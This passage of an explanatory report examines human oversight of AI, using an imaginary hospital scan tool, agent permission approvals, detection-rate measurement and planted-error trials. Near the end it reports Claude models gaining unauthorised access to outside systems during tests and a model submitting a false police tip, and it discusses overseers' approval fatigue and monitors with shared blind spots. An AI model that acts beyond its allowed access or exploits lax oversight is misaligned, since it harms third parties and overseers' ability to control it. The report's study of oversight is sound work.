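- a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities
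- insight into what the AI was good at and how it reached its grades
- a contribution that felt meaningful
- contact with other overseers, and a way to discuss grades with the AI

Two of the four groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each grade, because having one next to every answer made them feel they had to grade them all. They included only a button for finishing the whole task. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors, and another added a dancing penguin to make the AI more companionable. Faas and colleagues used a psychological model of what makes work satisfying to turn the results into twelve points for designers to consider. They warn that a humanlike AI may make people rely on it too much.

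The workshops involved only twelve young academics, who can't represent all overseers, and did not measure whether the new designs would help anyone catch more errors. What overseers enjoy may conflict with what makes them effective. Some participants liked checking the easiest tests. One was happier correcting grades that were too harsh than grades that were too generous, which could leave the generous ones uncorrected.

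Leaving out the button would also be a mistake at a hospital that relies on a signature for each cleared scan. But the hospital still has to say whether it wants the radiologist to search every cleared scan for missed bleeds or sample a few to estimate the tool's error rate.

### Making the job sustainable

People can't watch for rare errors indefinitely, so the hospital should mix checks of cleared scans with ordinary reporting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long shifts among several people. It also recommends removing productivity targets that punish careful checking. A radiologist with a quota of scans has a reason to agree with the tool every time.

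Overseers need to be able to stop or overrule the tool without penalty. Sterz and colleagues note that holding people accountable can make them more careful, but can also backfire. If radiologists have to file a report after overruling the tool but not after agreeing with it, they may go along with an output they doubt because they can't yet justify their doubt in writing. The hospital could ask for the same short note in both cases, and promise not to punish good-faith stops that turn out to be unnecessary. It should also not assign oversight to anyone who benefits when the tool's output is accepted.

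Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They also suggest planting known errors and giving overseers who miss them a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the employer measures. For example, a radiologist who knows that the software records reading time can leave a scan open while doing something else.

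Training should include real mistakes made by the system. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. The hospital could use a collection of bleeds its own tool has missed, and add new ones after each update. Radiologists should also read some scans regularly without the tool, even though the colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill people lose.

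### When the AI takes many actions in a row

An overseer of the head-scan tool checks one result per scan, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs commands and changes code, and it may ask its user for permission along the way. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the present design of such agents weakens the oversight it depends on. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

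1. Overseeing an agent takes attention, an up-to-date grasp of what it is doing, and expertise in the task.
2. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than people can review them, and the reviewer is usually also the user who wants the job finished.
3. People who rely on agents get less practice, so their expertise and critical thinking decline.
4. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next agents. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour agents whose plans are easy to skim.
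5. So the longer people oversee agents in this way, the worse they become at it, and the agents may become harder to oversee.

The second premise has the best support. The evidence for the third is mixed, comes from several fields, and includes many self-reports. The fourth describes something that could happen, and the paper calls the feedback loop "potential".

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent acts. Still, there is some sign of adaptation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic research which found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so more often, but they also interrupted the agent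 more often. They may have learned to step in when it matters, or they may have stopped reading the requests. The frequency of interruptions can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

### How carefully people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect overseer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous.

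In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which could explain a low detection rate but not why the rate fell during the session. It may have fallen partly because people who click through quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

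Independent survey evidence also suggests that some practitioners approve permission requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

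Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly less likely to approve its actions without a close look. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to do this than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not be enough. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

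Developers who inspected a line-by-line display of what the agent had changed were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without scrutiny. They may be more careful people, but a visible change is also easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

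### Choosing what people approve

Suppose the hospital adds an agent that handles the paperwork after each scan. It drafts letters, books follow-up appointments and closes finished requests. This takes about ten actions per scan, or 2,000 a day. People could oversee the agent in four ways, each with different drawbacks. All figures are illustrative.

| What a person reviews | Time per day | Main weakness |
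|---|---|---|
| Every action, at 20 seconds each | 11.1 hours | People stop reading the requests |
| One plan per scan, at 1 minute each | 3.3 hours | The agent may depart from its plan |
| A random 5% of actions afterwards, at 2 minutes each | 3.3 hours | Most errors take effect before anyone looks |
| The 60 riskiest actions, at 2 minutes each | 2 hours | Somebody has to decide in advance which are risky |

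Requiring approval for every action may suit a short task or an agent that nobody has used before, but the experiments suggest that at 2,000 requests a day, the approvals would provide little oversight. Reviewers who see one request at a time can also miss the combined effect of several. The agent might mark an appointment as a duplicate, cancel it, and close the request. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leave a patient without a follow-up scan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a request to earlier steps and shows their combined consequence.

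People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single requests. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite another study in which developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Checkpoints during the task can reveal when the agent has departed from its plan. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end.

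Random samples are good at revealing lasting faults. If the hospital's agent makes a serious error in one action out of 200, a daily sample of 100 actions has about a 39% chance of including at least one. Over a week, the chance rises to 97%. But the agent would make about 70 such errors that week, and reviewers would catch only three or four of them, after they had taken effect.

Reserving approval for high-stakes steps is probably the best use of people's time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. The Singapore document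 also suggests relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. That is reasonable for common actions, but a good record on thousands of letters is weak evidence that the agent will handle a rare cancellation correctly, and a good record also makes overseers complacent.

Fewer requests help only if people take more care over each one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways of overseeing an AI agent during a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some of the 113 participants decided on every action, some decided only on those that an automated reviewer referred to them, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues found that the standing rules blocked the fewest of the seven. Participants who wrote rules mostly chose "ask me", and then approved most of the overreaching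 actions themselves.

Automated checks can take over much of the routine work, though they need oversight too. In Anthropic's experiment, people rejected only six dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A human approval step like that one adds almost nothing, though people might do better if they saw only a few requests, each with its consequences spelled out.

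The hospital should therefore first rely less on approval. In more than half of the answers that Wu and colleagues received about giving agents more autonomy, respondents asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo those actions. Conventional software could prevent the agent from closing any request before a radiologist has reported the scan. It could also hold each cancelled appointment for two days before releasing the slot, so that a clerk who notices on Tuesday that the agent wrongly cancelled an appointment on Monday can still restore it.

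## Measuring how much risk the human check removes

A hospital may give its radiologists good displays, enough time and the authority to overrule an AI tool, and still not know how many of the tool's errors they catch. To find out, it has to measure the *detection rate on AI errors*, the share of the AI's errors that the overseer catches. People easily confuse this rate with the overseer's overall accuracy. At the imaginary hospital, the tool clears 164 scans a day, including two that show a bleed. A radiologist who agrees with every "clear" is right on 98.8% of these scans, but has a detection rate of zero because both bleeds are missed.

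### Errors that get through

The basic calculation is short:

errors that get through = AI errors × (1 − detection rate) + errors the overseer introduces

The last term covers cases where the AI was right and the overseer changed its output to a wrong one. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can itself add inaccuracies and biases. Without this term, an overseer who rejected every output would look perfect, because they would reject all the wrong ones.

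The hospital should do the calculation separately for missed bleeds and false alarms, since they cause different harms. For missed bleeds, the AI's errors are the two bleeds a day it clears. The overseer introduces an error by removing a correct mark from one of the 18 bleeds the AI flags.

Suppose a radiologist working without the tool catches 95% of bleeds, and so misses 1 of the day's 20 on average. With the tool, assume they catch 99% of the 18 flagged bleeds, because the mark draws their attention to the right place, and so miss 0.18 on average. How many of the other two they miss depends on how well they read the scans the tool cleared.

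| Illustrative figures | Missed among the 18 flagged bleeds | Missed among the 2 cleared bleeds | Total missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without the tool | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Tool without a radiologist | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both, 95% caught on cleared scans | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Both, 60% caught on cleared scans | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Both, cleared scans never read | 0.18 | 2.00 | 2.18 |

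At a detection rate of about 59%, the radiologist and the tool together miss as many bleeds as the radiologist would alone. Below that rate, the hospital would miss fewer bleeds if it switched the tool off and had radiologists read every scan as before, assuming it still had enough radiologists.

How effective a check looks depends on the comparison. At 60%, the radiologist cuts missed bleeds from the tool's 2.0 to 0.98, so the human check removes about half of the misses. But compared with having the radiologist work alone, using both gains the hospital almost nothing except speed. The hospital should publish both comparisons, because a supplier will prefer the more flattering one.

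The break-even point also depends on the quality of the tool. If a new scanner makes the tool miss four bleeds a day instead of two, radiologists have to catch about 79% of those misses to match their unaided performance. If the tool misses only one, catching 19% is enough. So a detection rate that was adequate may become inadequate when the tool gets worse, even though the radiologists are working just as well.

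For false alarms, suppose radiologists remove 90% of the tool's 18 wrong marks and wrongly report a bleed on 1% of the 162 scans that it correctly cleared. About 3.4 patients a day then get a false diagnosis, 1.8 from the tool and 1.6 from the radiologists. The formula doesn't determine how many such diagnoses are worth accepting to prevent one missed bleed, so somebody has to decide. Counting errors also treats a small, stable bleed like a large one, so it understates the risk that the check removes if radiologists mostly catch the large ones.

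### Why unaided accuracy is the wrong number

Putting the radiologist's 95% into the formula gives 0.28 missed bleeds a day, which is probably too low. The 95% is an average over easy and hard bleeds, and the ones the tool misses are probably harder than average for people too. Automation bias also makes the person checking the tool more likely to accept its answer.

The British eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers allows a rough estimate of how much this influence matters. Without AI prompts, the readers' median detection rate was 71%; with them, the rate was 39%. If the hospital's radiologists caught 71% of the bleeds that the tool missed, the total would be 0.76 missed bleeds a day. At 39%, it would be 1.40, more than with no tool at all. The study had only ten readers, who read mammograms, so a hospital can't use it to predict how its own staff will read head scans, but the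 result shows how wrong the optimistic figure could be.

### Dependence between errors

Nuclear engineers have long had a similar problem. One mistake by an operator may make the next more likely, for instance because the operator has misunderstood the situation. Multiplying the two error rates as if they were independent can make an accident look much less likely than it is. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on the *Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction* (THERP) deals with this by defining five levels of dependence.

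In the formulas, k is the chance of failing the second task if the two tasks are independent. For the hospital, k would be the radiologist's 5% miss rate, and the "first failure" would be the tool clearing a scan that shows a bleed.

| Dependence | Chance of the second failure, given the first | With k = 5% | Bleeds missed a day (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 5% | 0.28 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 9.8% | 0.38 |
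| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 18.6% | 0.55 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 52.5% | 1.23 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2.18 |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1, where 1 means certain failure. The weight on the 1 is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. In the hospital's case, the tool stops being worthwhile when this weight reaches about 38%, which is between moderate and high dependence.

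Using THERP this way is an extrapolation. Swain and Guttmann wrote it for people working in nuclear plants, and analysts choose one of its five levels of dependence by judging factors such as how close together two tasks are in time and space. Nobody has shown that these levels also describe a person checking a neural network.

The weights are poorly supported even in nuclear power. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that the handbook gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available. But engineers have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park estimated the weight for eight pairs of actions by students starting up a simulated reactor, and got values from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, so the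 exact values are unreliable. Still, the range suggests that a few fixed levels can't describe all pairs of tasks.

The same formula can be solved for the weight using the breast-screening results. The readers missed 29% of the difficult cancers without the AI and 61% with it, which gives a weight of about 45%, close to THERP's "high" level of dependence. This estimate comes from a single small study, and readers' medians are a crude input. Still, a hospital with no data of its own would be wise to calculate the high-dependence case before assuming independence.

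A newer method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, puts less emphasis on choosing a level of dependence. Analysts first ask whether two failures are independent or completely dependent. For cases in between, they work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. This carries over to AI more naturally. When the tool wrongly clears a scan, the radiologist has no mark to look at, the scan sits lower in the queue, and they may reach it at the end of a shift. Designers can change each of those conditions, which a level such as "moderate dependence" would not identify.

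### How much credit an alarm response gets

Chemical plants and refineries use a more cautious convention. In *layer of protection analysis*, engineers list the safeguards between a fault and an accident and estimate how much each one reduces the risk. They usually assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm at least one time in ten, so the response can reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most. They can claim that reduction only if the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment that has failed and the operator has a clear written response, training and enough time. They may claim a larger reduction if the alarm system meets the stricter requirements for safety equipment, but they need to justify it.

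For the head-scan tool, the ordinary limit would mean assuming that radiologists catch no more than 90% of the bleeds the tool misses, which leaves at least 0.38 missed bleeds a day. The radiologist is in a worse position than the plant operator, because the operator hears an alarm from a separate sensor, while the radiologist sees a scan marked "clear" by the system that made the mistake. The tenfold limit is a convention, not a measurement, but it is useful for testing a supplier's claims. A supplier who assumes that radiologists will catch 99% of missed bleeds is claiming a hundredfold reduction, ten times what a plant would normally credit to an operator responding to an alarm.

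Under the convention, dependent safeguards also count only once. If one operator has to answer two alarms about the same fault, the second alarm doesn't add a second factor of ten, because an operator who misunderstands the first may also misunderstand the second.

### Two people checking the same match

The EU's AI Act requires a second person to check the system's output in one case. If a remote biometric identification system matches someone's face to a record, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most damage.

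As an illustration, suppose two checkers each wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, ten of every 1,000 false matches get past both. At THERP's moderate level of dependence, about 23 do. At its high level, 55 do, so the second checker catches fewer than half of the 100 that the first let through.

The word "separately" rules out two people signing the same form together, but it doesn't clearly require more. The Act does not require the second checker to be unaware of the first one's answer, or either of them to judge the faces before learning that the software found a match. Even two people in different buildings would share one source of error, because the software picks out pairs of faces that look alike and both checkers see the same misleading resemblance. Each may also check less carefully because they know about the other.

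The two checks would be closer to independent if the checkers had different information. One could compare the faces while the other checked whether the suspect was in the country at the time. The deployer could also mix known false matches into the work and count how many get past the first checker and how many get past both. If 100 get past the first and 40 of those also get past the second, the second check caught 60% of the false matches the first missed, and the deployer doesn't have to guess how dependent the checks are.

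### Trials with planted errors

A hospital can measure its radiologists' detection rate before release by *planting* errors, which means inserting wrong outputs for cases where the organisers already know the right answer. The most useful errors to plant are ones the tool has made itself, because invented errors may be much easier to spot. The hospital can run the tool on old scans, find those with bleeds that the tool missed, and put them in the trial as cleared scans.

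If radiologists catch all of 29 planted errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that their detection rate is above 90%. If their rate were 90%, they would catch all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), and if it were lower, even less often.

| What the hospital wants to show with 95% confidence | Planted errors needed if radiologists catch all of them |
|---|---|
| Detection rate above 90% | 29 |
| Detection rate above 95% | 59 |
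| Detection rate above 99% | 299 |

A single miss raises the number of cases needed for the 90% claim from 29 to 46. Organisers should set the number of cases and the pass mark in advance, or they may be tempted to keep adding cases until the result looks good.

Results in the middle are harder to interpret. If radiologists catch 22 of 29, their measured rate is 76%, above the break-even point of 59%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 88%, so the hospital can't quite rule out that the tool is making things worse. It would need a larger trial or a different arrangement.

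These calculations assume that the cases are a fair sample and that catching one error doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. If the department's best radiologist catches twenty-nine errors, that is little evidence of how well a colleague on the night shift would do. The trial should include the people who will do the job, during their normal hours, with the usual phone calls and the busy evening queue. They should also read some comparable scans without the tool, so that the hospital can measure whether the tool helped as well as how the radiologist and tool perform together.

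### Rare errors and people who know they're being watched

Errors are usually far more common in a trial that plants them than in ordinary work. At the imaginary hospital, one cleared scan in 82 shows a bleed. Presenting 29 missed bleeds at that rate would take almost 2,400 scans, or about 159 hours of reading at 4 minutes a scan. Organisers will want to mix the 29 into a hundred scans so that they can finish in a day.

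That can make the result look much too good, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans and colleagues tested this with mammograms in 2013. They slipped a set of cases, half with cancer, into a screening clinic's ordinary workload over several months, so that cancers remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same set on its own, in one batch, they missed 12%.

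Being watched has a similar effect. Radiologists who know they are in a trial of the tool's errors will search the cleared scans more carefully than usual. A result from a short, announced trial is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of errors they catch in routine work. If they catch only half of the errors in the trial, they probably catch no more than that in routine work, and the hospital doesn't need a longer study to establish this.

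The alternative is to plant a few errors a week in live work. Staff should know that this happens, but not when. The software has to withdraw each planted scan as soon as the radiologist signs the report, so that nobody treats a patient based on it. The hospital must also make sure the extra reading doesn't delay real patients.

Trials of AI agents need particularly careful safeguards because an agent can act outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An organisation that plants errors in an agent's work should check that the test is isolated before relying on the results.

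### Human readiness levels

Developers often describe the maturity of a technology on a nine-level scale that NASA devised. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body, has a matching scale of *human readiness levels*, which describe how ready a system is for the people who will use it. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research and requirements. The later levels could look like this for the head-scan tool:

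| Level | What developers must have done | At the imaginary hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Modelled the work and tested parts of it | Radiologists try a mock-up of the reading list |
| 5 | Tried a prototype in simulations of parts of the task | They read old scans with planted errors |
| 6 | Demonstrated the mature design in a realistic setting | They work a full simulated evening shift |
| 7 | Tested the whole design in the workplace with typical users | They use the tool on live scans, with a second doctor reading every scan as a safeguard |
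| 8 | Tested and approved the finished system in operation | The clinical director approves routine use |
| 9 | Used it successfully, with systematic monitoring | The safety officer tracks detection rates |

A system can be at different levels on the two scales. A tool that hundreds of hospitals have bought is mature technology, but a hospital that plans to use it in a new way, such as leaving cleared scans until morning, may not have got beyond level 4 with its own staff. The readiness standard advises keeping the two levels aligned.

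### An air traffic tool that stayed at level 5

*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) presents a framework from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre that uses both scales. Assessors describe the system and its people, identify conditions that vary, and build critical scenarios from those conditions. They then judge the design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in up to ten areas, including safety, human factors, liability and efficiency. If they are too unsure to choose between two verdicts, they record both. Depending on the result, the designers either go back to fix problems or move on to the next readiness level.

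The main example is the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for Alicante Airport in Spain, which has one runway. The tool predicts when each aircraft will land and suggests an order for using the runway. When it proposes a change, the affected positions blink on the air traffic controller's screen. Controllers can reject the change by clearing a different aircraft. If they do nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the display.

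In one scenario, a controller is dealing with something else during those ten seconds and doesn't notice the change. They look back, hesitate over the unfamiliar order, and clear an aircraft for take-off because the display puts it next. By then an arriving aircraft is so close that its crew has to abandon the landing. This can happen even if the tool's prediction was correct. If it was wrong, perhaps because of unusual wind, there is even less time.

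In another scenario, the controller disagrees with the tool and lets a departing aircraft go first. This may force an arriving aircraft to go around if the tool was right, but it prevents a needless delay if the tool was wrong. The controller does the same thing in both cases, so counting rejected suggestions would not distinguish good oversight from bad.

Air traffic controllers tried the prototype in eight sessions in a realistic tower simulator. They found it useful as an extra safety net and liked its clear explanations, although some came late. The assessment did not show whether controllers would detect a wrong sequence, so Stroeve and colleagues recommend adding wrong advice to the simulations to measure how often they do. They also suggest combining that detection rate with a computer model of the runway, with varying reaction times for controllers and pilots, to estimate how often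 an undetected error would put two aircraft on the runway at once.

The assessors concluded that the tool had completed level 5 on both scales but not level 6, so it could not yet move to tests at the airport. They recommended making sequence changes more visible and providing more training on when the tool's advice is unreliable. They also recommended a prediction model trained on real flights, since the existing one had been trained on about 1,000 hours of simulator exercises. The development team accepted the recommendations.

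Projects often skip this kind of trial partly because it takes so much work. For the airport tool, the hazard workshop took seven people one day, while the simulation took eight people about 90 days. The framework did stop a promising prototype when the most important number was missing, but it needs more testing. Stroeve and colleagues have not compared it with other approaches, and their results for the airport tool are mostly qualitative. The framework also doesn't cover generative AI or systems that keep learning in use.

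### What to measure after release

No trial can show how people will behave after a year with a tool that is nearly always right, so the hospital has to keep measuring. It needs correct answers from a source other than the radiologist who did the checking, such as patients' final diagnoses or second readings of a random sample.

| Measure | How the hospital can get it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
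| The tool's own errors | Compare its outputs with final diagnoses | Some missed bleeds never come to light |
| Detection rate on those errors | Check which ones the first radiologist caught | Few errors make the rate uncertain |
| Errors that radiologists introduce | Review the marks they removed or added | Reviewers may side with a senior colleague |
| Override rate | Count how often radiologists change an output | It doesn't show who was right |
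| Time to discovery | Record when an error happened and when someone recognised it | Nobody can time an error that is still undiscovered |

Many organisations rely on the override rate because software can count it automatically, but it doesn't measure how many of the tool's errors people catch. Suppose the tool clears 4,920 scans in a month and misses bleeds on 60 of them. Radiologists report a bleed on 49 of the cleared scans, an override rate of 1%. If 48 of those overrides are correct, the radiologists have caught 80% of the missed bleeds. If only 12 are correct, they've caught 20% and given 37 patients a false diagnosis.

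The count of correct overrides can also stay level while many more bleeds go undetected. In an illustrative case, the tool at first misses two bleeds a day, and radiologists catch 60% of them, or 1.2. Later the tool misses four a day, and the radiologists, who have grown used to trusting it, catch only 30%, which is still 1.2. The number of bleeds that both miss has risen from 0.8 to 2.8 a day.

The override rate is still worth recording, because the safety officer should look more closely after a sudden change in either direction. But it can't be the only measure, and it makes a bad target because people will learn to agree with the tool if managers want a low rate, or make pointless corrections if managers want a high one.

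Sample size limits how fast the hospital can notice a change. If it checks a random sample of nine cleared scans a day, it usually finds three missed bleeds a month. If the safety officer sounds the alarm at seven, chance alone would set it off about once in 20 months, but if the tool's misses doubled, the alarm would go off in only about half of the months. Final diagnoses for every patient are far more informative, because they would normally reveal up to 14 missed bleeds a week. An alarm set at more than 25 a week would go off by chance about once in seven years, and would catch a doubling within the first week about two times in three.

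There is no agreed standard for measuring how much risk the human check removes. Gaube and colleagues say that testing whether human oversight meets legal requirements is an open problem, because the criteria are hard to turn into measurements. The prototype in Alicante had no defined method for monitoring risk during operation, and the assessors counted that against it.

### A false tip that took 81 days to reach the police

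On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about the case.

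The police learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic published this and other cases two days afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and says that the known cases had minimal impact.

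The 81 days include the time the company took to discover the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Ava Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, so discovery was the longer delay. An organisation should time the two delays separately, because better monitoring shortens the first and clearer notification rules shorten the second.

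A spam filter, not the people responsible for the AI, kept the tip from wasting a detective's time, so the absence of harm doesn't show that human oversight worked. If the form had gone straight to an investigator, the police would have had a false lead for 81 days. An organisation can learn more about its oversight from a near miss like this one than from a month without harm, provided that it asks who should have noticed the problem and when.

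The security incidents that Anthropic reviewed in September took even longer to find. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 test-run records had found three of them, but it left out a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set only in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Human review would have been impractical, taking about 153,000 hours at one minute per record. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

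That is less reassuring than it sounds. If we treat this as a planted-error trial, catching four incidents out of four shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 47%. The four incidents were also similar to each other, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. An incident that left no sign of internet access would have been among the 472 million records that the first scan set aside, much like a bleed in a medical scan that had been cleared. A Claude model reviewing the work of other Claude models may also share some of their blind spots.

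When an error repeats, the harm grows until someone notices it. Suppose the tool at the imaginary hospital starts to miss four bleeds a day instead of two, and radiologists still catch 60% of them. The department then misses about 0.8 more bleeds a day. This affects five or six patients if someone notices within a week, and about 63 if it takes 81 days.

### When to repeat the analysis

Measurements help only if somebody acts on them, so the hospital should decide before release which results will lead it to repeat its hazard analysis and what it will do in the meantime. It should also repeat the analysis for planned changes, such as a new model or scanner. The triggers below would catch unplanned changes (all figures are illustrative).

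| Trigger | Immediate action |
|---|---|
| More than 25 bleeds in a week among cleared scans | The safety officer stops the tool clearing scans |
| Radiologists catch fewer than 15 of the last 20 planted errors | A second radiologist reads the cleared scans |
| The override rate halves or doubles within a month | The safety officer reviews 100 recent cases |
| An error goes unnoticed for more than seven days | Staff find out which signal was missing or ignored |

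The limit of 15 out of 20 is stricter than the break-even rate of 59% because a count of 20 is imprecise. A department with a true rate of 59% would still reach 15 about one time in nine. If the hospital waited until the measured rate fell below 59%, it would often find out that the tool was doing more harm than good only after months of harm.

Each trigger needs a named person who can act without a meeting. A committee that meets monthly could take four weeks to consider a tool that has started to miss four bleeds a day. By then, about 22 more patients would have gone home with a bleed that the old arrangement would have caught.
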